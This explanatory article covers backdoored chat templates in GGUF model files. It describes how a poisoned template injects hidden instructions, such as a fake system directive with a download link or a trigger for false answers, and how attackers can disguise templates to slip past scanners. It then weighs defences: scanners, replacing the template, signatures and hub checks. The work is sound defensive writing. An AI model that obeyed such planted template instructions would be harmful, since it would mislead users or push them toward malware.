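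The timdedid template from November 2026, with its fake system directive and download address, fits this description well. Fogel and colleagues claim that the scanner would have flagged both of their files. This is less obvious for the false-answer backdoor, because the instruction they print contains no address or claim of authority and doesn't tell the model to conceal anything. They may have had a broader list of phrases in mind.

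The next table applies the two kinds of comparison and the three-element pattern to the designs that researchers and attackers have used, assuming the checker has the developer's original.

| Template | Comparing the text | Comparing prompts from ordinary conversations | Three-element pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fogel and colleagues | Shows the change | Shows nothing unless the trigger appears | Flags it, according to its designers |
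| BadTemplate | Shows the change | Shows the change | Misses it, because the code doesn't test the message |
| Mir2k | Shows the change | Shows the change | Misses it, for the same reason |
| timdedid | Shows the change | Depends on whether a conversation contains the trigger | Probably flags it |

*c4nary* uses a wider set of rules. It reads the template's code without running it, so it can examine a branch that would run only after a trigger, and an attacker's code never executes. Its eight strictest template rules produced 140 findings in the 28 repositories that failed its audit, but three of those rules produced none, so the audit provides little evidence about how well they work. The tool's detection rate is unknown.

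There is less evidence for the other scanners. Düzgün released gguf-radar with the findings about Mir2k and timdedid, and says it detects malicious templates and programs hidden at the end of a model file without running anything. Finding five malicious repositories doesn't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many others were online. KIberblick had not tested gguf-radar and advised readers to look at its code first and preferably run it in isolation.

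Promptfoo reports that ModelAudit, its general scanner for model files, at first flagged ordinary GGUF metadata as suspicious. After several rounds of corrections, the scanner raised no false alarms in a final run on 100 models. With that sample size, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3 percent.

Fogel and Omer Hofman of Fujitsu presented another scanner on 6 November 2026. It combines fixed rules with a classifier trained on many templates from the hub. The abstract of their talk, published by OWASP (2026), gives no error rates. The detection rate would be hard to estimate well anyway, because so few real attacks are available for testing.

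All of these scanners can miss an attack if the attacker expects a scan and disguises a template's logic or wording, a weakness that both Fogel and colleagues and *c4nary*'s developer acknowledge. A scan is therefore better at finding careless attacks than at showing that a file from an unknown source is safe.

### Replacing the template

A user who doesn't trust the bundled template can run the model without it. In llama.cpp, a widely used engine for GGUF files, the `--chat-template-file` option loads a template from a separate file. ThreatRoundup advises teams to use this option with a template they have reviewed. According to its README, llama.cpp also has a script for fetching a developer's official template.

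If the user replaces the bundled template, a backdoor in it can't work, because the template no longer affects the prompt. This holds even if the backdoor is disguised, since nobody has to recognize it.

Fogel and colleagues' shopping demonstration shows that this option completely determines the prompt. They used it to load their poisoned template from a separate file, and the model followed that template. A defender can use the same option to load a clean template.

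The replacement template has to suit the model, because a model can perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. Going back to the developer's template also discards any useful repairs the converter made, such as Unsloth's support for an extra kind of message. The option affects only the program started with it, so if a colleague opens the same file in LM Studio, the bundled template may still run.

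Changing the file itself avoids that last problem. Fogel and colleagues published a utility that writes a new template into a GGUF file without changing the weights. They built it to plant backdoors for their experiments, but it can also restore the developer's template. According to Düzgün, gguf-radar can rebuild a clean file with the same weights and strip out hidden programs.

Ollama sometimes replaces templates automatically. According to *ggufdoctor*'s documentation, when a user imports a GGUF file, Ollama compares its template with 37 known ones. If the template is fewer than 100 single-character edits from the closest match, Ollama uses one of its own curated templates instead. This could accidentally remove a very short planted instruction. But Ollama recognised only one of the ten real templates in *ggufdoctor*'s test collection, and Fogel and colleagues' backdoors worked about as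 well on Ollama as on other engines, so this automatic replacement is no substitute for a deliberate one.

Replacing the template doesn't change the weights, so it can't remove a backdoor in them. It also doesn't remove malicious code from other files in the same repository, such as pickle files or Python scripts. A Mir2k file would still contain the Windows program, stored after the weights, but the model's output would no longer include instructions for unpacking it.

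### Why sandboxes and input filters miss the attack

A sandbox stops code attacks like the one Peng found, but the template must still be able to write text into the prompt. Düzgün notes that C++ engines render templates without Python, so the usual code attacks don't work there, but a planted instruction still does.

(Sandboxes need maintenance even for their proper job. Elliott lists two flaws in Jinja2 itself that let templates escape its sandbox, which the developers fixed in versions 3.1.5 and 3.1.6.)

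An input filter fails because it reads the user's message before the template adds the attacker's instruction. A filter that read the finished prompt would also read the instruction, but it would then have to distinguish malicious system prompts from legitimate ones, as a judge of instructions does. The filter could instead compare each finished prompt with the one a trusted template would have produced, but anyone who has a trusted template could use it directly and skip the comparison.

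### Signatures and build records

A publisher signs a file by calculating its hash and signing the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the private key's owner signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. A build record adds details of how the publisher made the file, including the original model and conversion program. SLSA is a standard for such records in ordinary software, but GGUF files have no equivalent.

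Quantization changes the weights, so users can't verify a converted copy with the developer's signature on the original files. But a converter can copy the template exactly, so if the developer signed it separately, users could still verify it after the conversion.

Fogel and Hofman have proposed a similar scheme for CycloneDX, a standard format for listing software components. According to the OWASP abstract, the template would become a component that publishers can sign, and its hash and signature would be distributed with it. Converters who edit a template would have to sign their own version, so users would at least know whose edit they were running.

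A malicious template can have a valid signature. Mir2k could have signed the clean templates and then, days later, the malicious ones with the same key. Signatures protect users who insist on a signature from someone they already trust, but a trusted publisher can still make mistakes. Qwen could have signed both its source model and the GGUF release that didn't match it.

The checking tools have the same gap. *c4nary* and *ggufdoctor* are available from PyPI, the main public repository for Python software, which supports verifiable records of where a file came from. According to their PyPI pages, neither *c4nary* 0.3.1 nor *ggufdoctor* 0.3.0 has such a record. This is no reason to suspect either tool, but users who scan a template with one of them are trusting a program from someone they don't know.

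### Who should check templates

Pillar Security reported the problem to Hugging Face on 6 June 2025. Five days later, Hugging Face asked for more information, and the researchers explained how the site's interface contributes to the risk. On 13 June, Hugging Face decided that the problem concerned how the site displays templates and was not a vulnerability in its system. It planned no immediate change but would consider the issue in future versions.

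The researchers told LM Studio on 20 June, and it replied the same day that users are responsible for reviewing and trusting the models they download. Both replies come from Fogel and colleagues' summary, which doesn't quote them. Pillar Security published its first report on 9 July.

Hugging Face's decision was reasonable if the question was whether its software had malfunctioned. But the hub already scans pickle files for malware, which isn't a vulnerability in its system either, so the decision doesn't settle whether it should also check templates. LM Studio's answer would be more convincing if its model-browsing screen had shown users the templates they were supposed to review.

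Fogel and colleagues want everyone involved to treat templates as code that matters for security. They want hubs to control who writes templates and where they come from, rather than restrict what templates can do, which would break legitimate ones. In a February 2026 post, Fogel called for developers to sign their templates, for automatic detection of unusual conditions in uploads, and for tools that let users audit what they download. Fogel considers none of this technically difficult and sees adoption as the obstacle. Pillar Security, which sells such checks, has released a free template scanner.

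The paper is less clear about who should do the scanning. Its countermeasures section calls a hub-wide scanner "a community responsibility", while its conclusion includes distributors and platform operators among those responsible. The hub is in the best position to run the scanner because it receives every upload.

Hugging Face does not appear to have announced any new check on templates since the November attacks. KIberblick's article of 29 November and ThreatRoundup's of 2 December mention no change in how the hub scans templates, and both direct their advice to people who download models. Hugging Face's removal of the five repositories is consistent with its 2025 position, because a hub can remove malicious files that others report without looking for them itself.
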